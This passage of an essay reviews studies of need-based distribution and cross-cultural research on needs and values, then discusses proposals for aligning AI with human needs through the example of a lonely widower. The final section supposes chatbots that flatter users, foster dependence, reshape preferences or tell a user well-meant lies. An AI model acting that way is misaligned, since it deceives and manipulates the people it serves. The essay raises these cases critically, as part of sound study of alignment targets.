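People can be responsible for their own needs, as when a skier breaks a leg. In *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, Bauer and Romann asked 400 German adults to divide 1,000 logs between two people who had chopped 500 each. Usually one of the two needed more wood because a metabolic disease meant they had to keep their room warmer. In half the cases this person was born with the disease, and in the other half they had caused it by smoking heavily against a doctor's advice.

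The needier person got about 58% of the wood on average. Smoking reduced that share by only 1.7 percentage points, or 17 logs, so a smoker still got more than half. Bauer, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Need, Equity, and Accountability*, had earlier found that people were more sensitive to how little someone had contributed than to how much someone needed. Most of the studies they review found that people give less to those who are to blame for their own need, but a few found no clear effect. According to Miller, when there is plenty for everyone, only politically conservative people seem to want to withhold help from those who are to blame.

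Bauer and Romann's results also show that people are far from dividing things purely by need. In one case, one person needed 1,800 logs and the other needed 200. The researchers' regression implies that participants gave the first person about 656 logs and the second about 344, at least when neither was to blame. That would leave the first person 1,144 logs short and the second with 144 to spare. Participants probably thought that people had some claim to the wood they had chopped, or that it was reasonable to save some for later winters.

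Each participant in this experiment saw only one kind of need, and it made no significant difference whether the wood was for survival or for a studio. Yet when participants rated all four kinds afterwards, they rated survival and decency well above belonging and autonomy. Bauer and Romann suspect that the long descriptions were too similar for the differences to stand out. People may therefore rank needs this way only when they compare them side by side, which governments often have to do but a person answering a single request for help does not.

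### When a need is fully met

People seem to attach special importance to the point at which someone has enough. Weiss, Bauer and Traub (2017), in *Needs as reference points*, asked 116 people in Hamburg, nearly all students, to imagine a regional parliament deciding how much living space to build for each household. Some learned that 1,000 units would be cramped but barely enough for a decent life. They then rated how just it would be to provide various amounts, from 0 to 2,000 units.

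Almost everyone gave a rating of 0% if the government built nothing. The average rose to only about 27% at 800 units, then jumped to about 70% at 1,000 and rose more slowly after that. Another group, who weren't told what people needed, gave ratings that rose in almost a straight line.

This would be strange advice for a government. The last 200 units below the threshold raised the rating by more than the first 800 did, so giving a cramped family a little more space would apparently be better than housing a homeless one. Miller finds this hard to defend. He compares it to owing one person £200 and another £400, and having only £200 to repay them. Paying off the smaller debt in full might be satisfying, but justice doesn't seem to require it.

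A follow-up suggests that people don't want to neglect the worst off. Weiss and his coauthors showed 117 other people cases in which four households had different amounts of space. When all four had too little, participants generally thought the more equal divisions were more just, even though the earlier ratings implied that getting some households closer to the threshold would be more just. Perhaps ratings jumped in the original experiment because participants were relieved that the government had finally done its duty.

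The people in the story had agreed on 1,000 units as the minimum. The experiment shows that people respond to a minimum once they are told about it, but it doesn't show whether they would agree on what the minimum is.

### Playing for money

People who divide imaginary firewood give up nothing by being generous. In *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger had groups of three divide 24 points worth real money. Each player had a threshold, and those who reached it went on to a stage where they could earn more by doing sums, counting letters and answering quiz questions. One player could make a deal with either of the others, and the deal fixed what all three got. A purely selfish pair would leave the third player with nothing.

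Many pairs were more generous than that. When the three players' thresholds were 5, 1 and 1 points, all three reached theirs in 78% of groups. When the thresholds were 5, 9 and 9, this happened in only 28%, although 23 points would have been enough. Players were especially unlikely to get what they needed if they needed more than an equal share of eight points. So people do give up money to meet others' needs, but less often when it costs them more or leaves them with less than the person they are helping.

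In these games, players "needed" points only to stay in the game, much as Fletcher's candidate needs delegates to win a nomination. People might make larger sacrifices for someone who was freezing. But the games do show that people act on concern for others' needs even when it requires some sacrifice.

In real life, people often can't see what others need. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2024), in *More Satisfaction, Less Equality*, found that when needs were visible, more of them were met but the points were shared less equally. They connect this with a problem for welfare states, where support is meant to protect the dignity of people in need, but checking whether their claims are genuine can violate it.

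### Who took part, and what they were asked

These experiments cover a fairly narrow range of people. Pölzler (2023), in *How to Do Empirical Political Philosophy*, examined 18 studies that Miller cites. Seven had participants from the United States and seven from Germany, and 14 used only or mostly students. The exceptions include a European survey in which 84% of people in Malta, but only 57% in the Czech Republic, thought that meeting basic needs was the most important part of justice. The firewood studies used broader samples of adults, but only in Germany. Bauer's English summary of the German vignette studies, which The Experimental Philosophy Blog announced in October 2025, translates a 2024 text and adds no other countries.

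Only five of the 18 studies asked people what would be *just*. Others asked what they would prefer or do, which someone might answer by predicting their own behaviour. Most of the studies were about health, food or education, so they provide little evidence about the societal needs that Miller recognises, such as suitable clothes or the chance to marry.

People's answers can't show that needs are objective. Pölzler complains that Miller sometimes moves too quickly from people distinguishing needs from preferences to the two really making different claims on us. In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told participants what each person needed, and participants only had to decide how much it mattered. When 92 out of 100 people give survival the highest rating, that is evidence that they share a *value*. This fits the view that needs are objective, but it fits equally well with Brandon's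 view that the importance of needs rests on widely shared evaluations.

Pölzler thinks researchers should also study what ordinary people mean by "basic need". Social scientists often treat it as a technical term and define it to suit their purposes. But people use the idea in everyday life, and a theory that ignores how they use it may seem incomprehensible or irrelevant to them. Most researchers define basic needs as objective and universal, but the study *Broad, subjective, relative* found that English speakers tend to think of them as partly subjective and relative. If that is right, people may put needs ahead of tastes without believing that needs are objective, though they could be mistaken about whether needs are objective.

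## Whether needs vary less across cultures than values

People everywhere could share a need that none of them had noticed. So to find out whether needs vary less than values, researchers have to look at how people fare as well as what they say.

### What would count as evidence

If a need is universal, meeting it should benefit people everywhere, whether or not they value it. A trader who boasts of sleeping four hours a night still makes fewer mistakes after sleeping eight. Values would vary more than needs if people in different places ranked what matters to them differently.

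Psychologists have stricter tests for needs. According to *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, meeting a psychological need should directly make people feel better, and frustrating it should directly make them feel worse. Meeting it for years should also bring lasting benefits, such as better mental health. Chocolate may cheer people up in every country, but it would fail these tests because people who never eat it don't become depressed.

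The evidence about needs is therefore mostly about what benefits people, while the evidence about values is mostly about what people say matters to them, so comparing the two again partly means comparing facts with opinions.

### Needs in 123 countries

The widest study of needs is by the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener, who in 2011 analysed Gallup polls of 60,865 people in 123 countries. The pollsters had asked, among other things, whether people could afford food and shelter, felt safe, had someone to count on and had chosen how to spend their time the day before.

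In every region, people whose needs were better met tended to report greater wellbeing. Their judgements of their lives as a whole depended most on food and shelter, while their positive feelings depended most on company and respect. The benefits were also largely independent of each other. For example, hungry people with friends felt better than hungry people without them, although Maslow's hierarchy might suggest that friends matter little to someone who is hungry.

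In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) note that studies like this one don't directly compare how much people in different countries benefit, and that few check whether the questions mean the same thing in each country.

Chen and most of the researchers who have tried to fill these gaps use self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, all human beings have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, competence is feeling able to achieve your goals, and relatedness is feeling close to other people. In this theory, cultures can differ in how much they value these things and in how people get them, but no one can do well without them.

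### Do people benefit from what they don't prize?

Chen's first study involved 324 Chinese school pupils and 359 Belgian psychology students. They rated how much they had of each of the three things and how important each was to them. The researchers then compared these ratings with a measure of wellbeing that combined high self-esteem with few symptoms of depression.

Autonomy and competence each predicted wellbeing, with coefficients of 0.36 and 0.41. The first figure means roughly that a student with one standard deviation more autonomy than another, and with the other two needs equally met, would score 0.36 standard deviations higher on wellbeing. Relatedness made no separate difference. The results did not differ significantly between the two countries, and students who rated a need as less important seemed to benefit just as much from having it met.

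However, few of these students can have thought the needs unimportant. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings of importance ranged from 3.93 for competence in China to 4.68 for relatedness in Belgium. The questions about autonomy also worked badly in China, where students' answers to them were only weakly related to one another.

The second study used a new questionnaire and 1,051 university students from Beijing, Lima, Flanders and the American Midwest. It separated having a need met from having it frustrated, since being lonely is worse than merely lacking close friends. These are the coefficients for each need, after allowing for things like income and satisfaction with one's health:

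| Need | Meeting it and life satisfaction | Meeting it and vitality | Frustrating it and depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Competence | No clear link | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Again, the links did not differ significantly between countries. This time the researchers asked students how much they *desired* more of each thing, and the desire made no significant difference to the benefit either. But for autonomy, they asked how much students would like a life in which others no longer pressured them. A student who cared about freedom might have little desire for this change because nobody was pressuring her. The students whose autonomy was most frustrated did tend to want the change most.

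So we can't learn much from either study about people who really don't value a need. Chen and colleagues mention better evidence from earlier research, in which people who avoid intimacy and say close relationships are unimportant to them also seemed to benefit from closeness.

Failing to find a difference between countries is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The researchers tested their main claims on half the sample, with fewer than 150 students from each country, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. And some questions about needs resemble the questions about wellbeing. For example, agreeing that "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" counts as a sign of frustrated competence, but depressed people in any culture would probably agree with this more often than others.

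Larger studies have since found similar links. *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of 48,550 people in 27 countries. In every country, the three needs were strongly related to happiness, life satisfaction, a sense of meaning and fewer symptoms of depression. Small samples therefore can't explain the links, but depression might make people feel less free and less capable, instead of the other way round.

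Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025, *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*) gave Chen's questionnaire to 76,597 people in 32 countries. They found "partial-to-strong" measurement invariance, meaning that answers to the different questions related to one another in much the same way across 22 languages. This makes it more reasonable to compare countries, but it does not show that the questionnaire measures needs, since questions about enthusiasm for football could probably produce equally consistent answers.

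There is still less evidence from outside rich countries. *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing* proposes a universal theory of wellbeing but acknowledges that most of the research behind it comes from North America and Europe. It adds that many supposed universals turned out to be specific to certain cultures, though others held up when anthropologists examined them.

### Autonomy and independence

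Autonomy is the most disputed of the three needs. Critics such as the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama think it reflects a Western ideal of the independent individual. In a 1999 experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, children worked on puzzles that they had chosen themselves or believed somebody else had chosen for them. White American children did best with puzzles they had chosen, while Asian American children did best with puzzles they thought their mothers had chosen.

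Defenders of self-determination theory reply that autonomy means acting willingly, which is different from acting independently. A child may be glad to do a puzzle her mother picked, while a child who has to choose for herself may feel pressured. Chen and colleagues cite studies of teenagers in Belgium, China and Greece that distinguished who made a decision from whether the teenager felt pressured. In these studies, feeling willing was more closely related to wellbeing than deciding alone was.

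This distinction is reasonable, and it also affected Chen's questionnaire. The researchers dropped four questions that did not work the same way everywhere, three of them about autonomy. Two of those three had caused problems in China, where having "a real say" and doing things "my own way" may suggest independence. Dropping the four questions made the remaining comparison fairer, but it also removed some of the points on which cultures differed.

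It also makes autonomy a very general need, so Soper's dilemma applies to the questionnaire too. A woman who is happy for her father to choose her husband is autonomous in this sense. The finding that everyone benefits from autonomy would therefore not show that everyone needs to be free to choose their own spouse, which is closer to the claim Markus and Kitayama doubt.

Even in the general sense, autonomy may not benefit everyone equally. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, combined 90 reports about schoolchildren and distinguished four views:

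- Strict universalists expect autonomy to have the same effects in every culture.
- On the compensatory view, it helps people more where they seldom get it, as water is more welcome to the thirsty.
- On the cultural matching view, it helps people more where their culture prizes it.
- Strict relativists think psychological needs belong entirely to particular cultures.

Children who felt more autonomous generally had higher wellbeing and fewer problems such as depression. The link with wellbeing was stronger in East Asia than in the United States, Canada or northern Europe, and stronger in collectivist countries than in individualist ones. This fits the compensatory view and is the opposite of what Markus and Kitayama would predict. But the link with depression and similar problems was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe, which the compensatory view does not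 easily explain.

If these links differed in strength, that would not show that people have different needs. Vitamin D tablets probably do more good in Oslo in January than in Nairobi, where people get plenty of sun, but people in both cities need vitamin D. The same reasoning could make the universal claim too easy to defend, since any weak link could be explained away by saying that people already had enough. It would count against the theory if autonomy did people no good in a place where they had little of it.

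A few studies suggest that autonomy matters less in some cultures. Vite and colleagues describe one in which Chinese children with more competence and relatedness had fewer depressive symptoms, while autonomy made no significant difference. But in an Australian study, pupils who felt more autonomous had slightly more negative feelings, which a cultural hostility to autonomy is unlikely to explain. Among 90 reports, one would expect a few odd results by chance.

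### What people call necessities

Poverty researchers have asked what nobody should have to do without. In 1983, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked a sample of British people which of 35 items were necessities. More than nine in ten chose heating, an indoor toilet and a home free of damp. Only about half chose a television, and about one in seven chose cigarettes. Richer and poorer people largely agreed. But the answers changed over time. Fewer than half of respondents thought a telephone was a necessity in 1983, and about seven in ten did by 1999.

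When researchers in South Africa asked a similar question in 2006, large majorities named electricity, warm clothes and a house that could stand up to the weather. They also named a place of worship nearby, which probably would not have ranked near the top in Britain. In a 2007 survey of the European Union, people in all 27 countries gave broadly similar answers, though these countries have much in common.

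These surveys are easier to compare with surveys of values than Chen's study is, because they collect opinions. Agreement is greatest on things that keep people warm, dry and healthy, and weaker on things whose usefulness depends on local habits.

### A shared ranking of values

Surveys of values have found more agreement across cultures than one might expect. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz proposes that people in all cultures recognise ten kinds of value. These form a circle, in which neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. Power, for example, is next to achievement and opposite universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. So people who care a lot about wealth and status usually care less about equality.

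People can share the circle's structure and still have different priorities. An ambitious banker and a selfless nurse could rank the ten values in opposite orders and both fit the circle perfectly.

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) asked whether people also share priorities. Respondents rated more than 50 specific values, such as honesty and social power, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers averaged these ratings into scores for the ten kinds. They compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, about 14,000 teachers from 56 countries, and about 19,000 students from 54.

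| Value | Roughly, caring about | National samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The good of people close to you | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for yourself | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | The good of all people and of nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | 5 | 5 | 6 |
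| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Customs and religion | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most countries were close to these averages. Across the 13 national samples, each country's ratings correlated with those of the others at 0.92 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement about which values matter more and by how much. The lowest correlation was 0.80, for Chile.

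But a high correlation can hide important disagreements. Suppose people in two imaginary countries give these average ratings:

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Country B | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation is about 0.80, mainly because both countries put kindness to family and friends at the top and power at the bottom. But A puts self-direction well above tradition, while B puts tradition above self-direction. If a daughter wants to marry outside her religion, most parents in A might accept it and most in B might not. Schwartz and Bardi found that teachers' and students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten values.

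Teachers and students in the black African samples were a major exception. They put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Students' ratings in the six African countries had an average correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide ratings. The data from some of these samples were unreliable, perhaps because rating abstract words on a nine-point scale is an odd task. But the ratings from the African samples closely matched each other, so the difference was probably real.

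Africa was also poorly represented, since its only national sample consisted of employed white people in one South African town. The worldwide ranking is therefore good evidence of agreement across much of the world, but not all of it.

### Growing apart since 1981

The World Values Survey asks about more specific matters. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 of the survey's questions between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they put the countries' average answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured their spread. If the spread grew from one round to the next, the countries' answers were becoming less alike.

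The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about individual freedom, by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. When their countries first took part, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis said that obedience was an important quality in a child. By the latest round, the figure was 18% in Australia and 49% in Pakistan.

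Countries' values can also grow further apart while changing in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average rating for the acceptability of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

The divergence could therefore be temporary, with slower countries catching up later. *Cultures and Persons* describes research by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who found that values favouring individual freedom had risen in almost every country sampled, and fastest in those with knowledge economies. Jackson and Medvedev are less sure that other countries are on the same path. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers rose steadily in the West and Latin America but were stable across Asia and Africa. Greater wealth was associated with more distinctive values in Europe,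 but not in Asia or Africa.

The divergence was small and slowed over time. Across all 40 questions, the spread grew by about 0.004 per round on the scale from 0 to 1. In 33 countries with data from three decades, values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries also became more alike.

These results don't contradict Schwartz and Bardi's. Schwartz and Bardi asked people about values like honesty and loyalty, while the World Values Survey included questions about things like divorce. An Australian and a Pakistani might both rank loyalty to family highly and still disagree about whether a woman may leave a miserable marriage.

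### Comparing like with like

Needs seem much more universal than values if we compare relatedness with attitudes to divorce. Relatedness is a very abstract description of a need, while "divorce is justifiable" is a fairly specific value. If we instead compare benevolence with the claim that old people need to live with their children, values seem more universal than needs.

How much autonomy seems to vary across cultures depends on how it is described. In self-determination theory, it is a universal need. Schwartz calls something very similar "self-direction", which includes freedom and choosing one's own goals, and treats it as a value that most countries rank high and some rank low. The World Values Survey breaks it into questions about topics such as abortion and obedience in children, and countries' answers to these have diverged. A Nigerian student who ranks conformity first among her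 values and self-direction near the bottom may still be happier when nobody pressures her. Chen's theory predicts that she will be, and studying students like her would test the theory better than another study of Belgians.

We also can't treat the two sets of findings as independent. Schwartz derived his ten values from three requirements he considered universal: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with each other, and the need of groups to survive. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence ranks first because families and other small groups would fall apart without it, and that people must also work and get some pleasure if the group is to prosper. They offer this explanation as plausible, not proven. If it is right, people share values partly because they share needs, and evidence that values converge would also be evidence that needs do.

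People's own reports of whether they have what they need are also hard to compare across countries. The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories about happiness, health, relationships, character and similar topics. Average scores were highest in Indonesia and lowest in Japan. These scores don't show that the Japanese, who live longer than almost anyone, have the most unmet needs, since they may give more modest answers or hold themselves to a higher standard. The study also counts good character as part of flourishing, which is defensible but hardly neutral.

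Chen and Martela partly avoid this problem by looking for links within each country. If all Japanese people gave modest answers, those with close friends would still report greater wellbeing than those without. But comparing people within a country doesn't help if the measure favours one culture's standards. Chen's first study counted self-esteem as wellbeing, and some cultural psychologists deny that thinking highly of oneself is a mark of a good life in East Asia. The Global Flourishing Study plans to survey the same people every year, which should at least make it easier to see whether people make friends before or after they start to feel better.

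We can check the effects of unmet bodily needs without asking anyone how they feel. A pregnant woman needs roughly 250 micrograms of iodine a day, and if she gets far too little, her child may have permanent brain damage, whether she lives in the Alps or the Himalayas. This claim is more specific than almost anything in the surveys of values, yet it applies everywhere. It is hard to find a value that people share in as much detail. Nearly all societies condemn murder, but they disagree about whether executions, honour killings and abortions are murder.

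People do share some moderately specific values. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives and returning favours. All but one of the 962 judgements they found were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance. But the researchers found that societies seem to differ in which of the seven matter most, so a man choosing between his brother and his chief may get different advice in different places.

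For close relationships, needs probably still vary less across cultures than values do, but the difference is smaller than the surveys suggest. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Bucharest that began in 2001. Researchers took 136 babies and toddlers who were living in institutions and chose at random which of them would go to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with about 73 for the others. People can see this as a benefit without sharing Romanian values. The experiment shows that small children need more individual care than these institutions gave them, but not whether that care has to come from two parents, a grandmother or a whole village.

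Autonomy is the hardest case for the view that needs vary less across cultures than values. If researchers define it broadly enough to include willing obedience, people seem to benefit from it nearly everywhere, but people in most societies also say they value something like it. If they define it more specifically, to include having "a real say", questions about it don't work the same way in China as elsewhere, much as opinions about obedience have diverged between Australia and Pakistan. There is little evidence so far, under either definition, that the need for autonomy is more widely shared than the value.

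## Proposals to align AI with human needs

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use AI systems each month. Whoever trains such a system has to decide what it should serve, which researchers call the alignment target. The target could be the user's instructions, preferences, interests, needs or values. People in Australia and Pakistan disagree about obedience and divorce, but pregnant women in both countries need iodine. An AI company with customers in both might therefore want to build its products around needs and stay out of arguments about values.

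A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Its makers then train it further. In one common method, paid workers compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. This makes the workers' preferences the target, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. In another method, the company writes principles and trains the chatbot to follow them.

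### One lonely man, seven targets

An 85-year-old widower who lives alone and wears an alarm button round his neck might well use a chatbot. Suppose one such man, Walter, types "Talk to me until I fall asleep" at eleven every night.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets for alignment and treats needs as part of a person's interests. Separating needs from interests makes seven targets, and an AI would respond differently to Walter's request depending on which one it followed.

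| Target | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep talking until he is asleep, even if that takes until five in the morning |
| Intentions | Help him to settle down, since he presumably wants to sleep as well as to talk |
| Revealed preferences | Do whatever has kept him talking on other nights |
| Informed preferences | Do what he would ask for if he knew, for example, that his neighbours play cards on Tuesdays |
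| Interests | Do whatever would make his life go best, such as persuading him to join a choir |
| Needs | Help him to get enough sleep and to have somebody he is close to, and otherwise leave his life alone |
| Values | Do what it ought to do by his standards or his society's, such as respecting his independence or urging him to ring his daughter |

Hardly anyone wants an AI system to follow instructions literally. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. A system that understood people's intentions would avoid this mistake, but people can also intend foolish or cruel things.

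Gabriel raises more objections to revealed preferences, which a program infers from what people do. Many goals could explain the same behaviour, and we can observe only the choices people have faced. If nobody has ever invited Walter to play cards, we can't tell from his habits whether he would go. People also choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others. Their preferences may also be adaptive. Walter, for example, may be asking for a chatbot only because he has given up on visitors. Using informed preferences would correct for ignorance, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt himself or someone else.

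Having AI serve people's interests deals with much of this. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about what it is rational to aim for, since most accept that health, shelter, education and relationships are part of a good life. But people aren't entitled to everything that is in their interest. It might be best for Walter if his daughter visited every evening, but she has a job and children of her own. We need a principle for weighing her claims against his, and a list of their needs doesn't provide one.

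Gabriel therefore favours values, in the form of principles that can combine a person's own wishes with limits on what anyone may do. He defines values as facts about what is good or bad, but points out that even if such facts exist, designers can in practice only align AI with *beliefs* about them. The same applies to needs, because designers would have to rely on somebody's belief about what Walter needs. The only advantage of needs is that we can test some of these beliefs more easily.

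Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory. Later researchers have started from his comparison, though some reject his definition of values.

### From preferences to needs, roles and values

In *Needs and artificial intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) called for "needs-aware" AI. They define a need as something necessary for the wellbeing or functioning of a person, an organisation or a society, and distinguish it from its satisfiers, the things that meet it. They want researchers to make needs measurable, so that AI systems can use them in decisions and people can check afterwards whether the systems met those needs.

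They admit that different disciplines and cultures don't share a definition of needs, and they ask how an AI system could serve needs without one. They also expect AI to create needs. After a year of bedtime conversations, Walter may be unable to sleep without the chatbot. He would then need it, rather as Frankfurt's addict needs a drug, and a system that gave every need the same weight would have a reason to keep him dependent.

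Calls to align AI with human needs have led to more discussion of needs than measurement of them. Laukkonen and colleagues first ask how to make AI systems "align with our needs", but then choose human flourishing as their goal, which is much broader.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, attacked the target that most AI research had taken for granted. One of their complaints concerns how programs infer preferences from behaviour. Many programs assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer. In the standard formula, the probability of a choice c is

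P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, he chooses at random.

Suppose that every night Walter either opens the chatbot or rings his daughter, and that he opens the chatbot on 95% of nights. This fits if he prefers the chatbot by 1 unit of utility and has a β of 3, because 1 / (1 + e⁻³) is about 0.95. It fits equally well if he prefers the chatbot by 3 units and has a β of 1. It also fits if he prefers ringing his daughter by 1 unit and has a β of −3, which means that he reliably does the opposite of what he prefers. He might do this because he longs to ring her but is afraid of being a nuisance. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a program can't rule out hypotheses like this one just by favouring simpler explanations.

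They also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, sometimes on the spot. People may also have no single scale for comparing those values, as Clara has none for comparing travelling with the cello. So they propose aligning each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role, and letting everyone the system affects help to negotiate those standards. A good night nurse, for example, will chat with a patient who can't sleep but won't try to become his only friend. Standards for artificial companions are harder to settle because people have had only a few years to think about what makes a good one, compared with centuries for nurses.

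Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, keep values as the target but think Gabriel's definition is too vague to use. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". If you are looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

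To collect such criteria, the researchers had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to three divisive requests. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. The chatbot helped participants move from slogans such as "pro-choice" to criteria such as whether the answer helps her find people with more life experience. Participants then said which of two criteria was wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair, even if others had not judged their criteria the wisest.

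This is impressive for such divisive subjects. If the researchers asked about Walter, some people might say that the answer should comfort him tonight, others that it should help him find company, and most might agree on which was wiser. But the graph would record the held values of 500 Americans, and people in a country where old men live with their sons might produce a different graph. The researchers also left the last stage, training a model on the graph, for later work.

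The two groups have since begun working together. Tan, Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord now argue that markets and other institutions, as well as AI systems, should rely on richer descriptions of what people value than their preferences provide. Others, discussed below, accept only half of the argument.

### Recent proposals

The chatbot may also change Walter's preferences. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers usually treat a person's goals as fixed before the system starts to serve them. This is a poor assumption about a companion. People tend to feel they are in a relationship when each side affects the other, nobody else could take the other's place, and the past carries over into the present. A chatbot that remembers the name of Walter's late wife and runs his errands could give him all three impressions,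 whether or not it feels anything.

If a year of conversations with a chatbot makes someone prefer it to their neighbours, the chatbot will perfectly satisfy preferences it helped to produce. Because AI can shape preferences in this way, Kirk and colleagues appeal to basic psychological needs, much like those in self-determination theory. They describe three dilemmas: between a person's wellbeing now and later, between influencing people and protecting their autonomy, and between AI companionship and human bonds.

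Perhaps the best argument for targeting needs is that a chatbot can probably change what Walter wants far more easily than it can change what happens to an old man who has nobody close to him. But targeting needs doesn't resolve the third dilemma by itself, because we would first have to know whether the chatbot satisfies the need for close relationships or is only one of Max-Neef's pseudo-satisfiers.

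Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose "positive alignment", in which AI would support human and ecological flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing includes health, meaning, good character and close relationships. A chatbot can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter people or waste their time. They compare most safety research with twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness much more than happiness.

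They recognise that this could become paternalistic, so they argue that users should define their own flourishing. They distinguish "consented guidance", where a person authorises a system to hold them to their own higher aims, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else chooses the aims. Walter could ask the chatbot to stop at midnight and nag him about the choir, while another user could choose a chatbot that simply follows instructions.

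This proposal is attractive, but people change their minds. At noon Walter asks the chatbot to stop at midnight, and at midnight he begs it to go on. Both requests are his, but if the chatbot obeys the first, it overrides what he wants at midnight, and if it obeys the second, his consent at noon to being stopped has no effect. Laukkonen and colleagues would probably favour the first, because it expresses a higher-order goal. But someone might make a strict resolution in a fit of guilt and be right to abandon it.

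In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) agree with Tan and colleagues that preferences are the wrong target, but they don't trust negotiation either, since people with bad values might negotiate bad standards. They want a fixed floor for every AI system, with room for different values above it. The floor is a set of goals rather than a list of needs. Each system should be as competent as it can be within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these goals objective because people can check them against something other than users' approval, such as whether a forecast came true.

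Honesty is an important limit on any system that aims at people's good. A chatbot that learned to get Walter out of the house by whatever means worked might tell him, falsely, that his neighbours had been asking after him. Kazeev and Phan call this the "paternalism loophole". A system that aims at good outcomes learns to tell people whatever will do them good, just as one that aims at approval learns to tell them what they like to hear. Kazeev and Phan would therefore rule out lying altogether rather than weigh it against its benefits. A system that aimed to meet needs would require the same rule.

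But their floor leaves out the need for contact with other people, which a floor of needs would include. They measure competence by the user's own goal, and Walter's goal is to have someone to talk to. A chatbot could keep him company competently, accurately, honestly and lawfully every night while he lost touch with everyone he knew.

One could also look for the target in evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain human behaviour by natural selection. On this view, human values are the preferences that humans evolved to have, and AI systems could learn about them from science without first settling disputes in moral philosophy. This approach also explains some of our mistakes. People evolved a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, and it now gives many of them diabetes. Similarly, Walter's ancestors had no reason to be wary of friendly conversation, because only other people could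 provide it.

This approach lets us discover values, but it gives us no way to choose which of them to serve. Evolution explains both Walter's pleasure in chatting and his need for allies who can fetch a doctor. When the two conflict, someone has to decide between them, perhaps by asking what Walter would want on reflection. Natural selection also favoured traits that helped our ancestors have descendants, and these probably include some that few people would want an AI system to serve, such as a readiness to hate outsiders.

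### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

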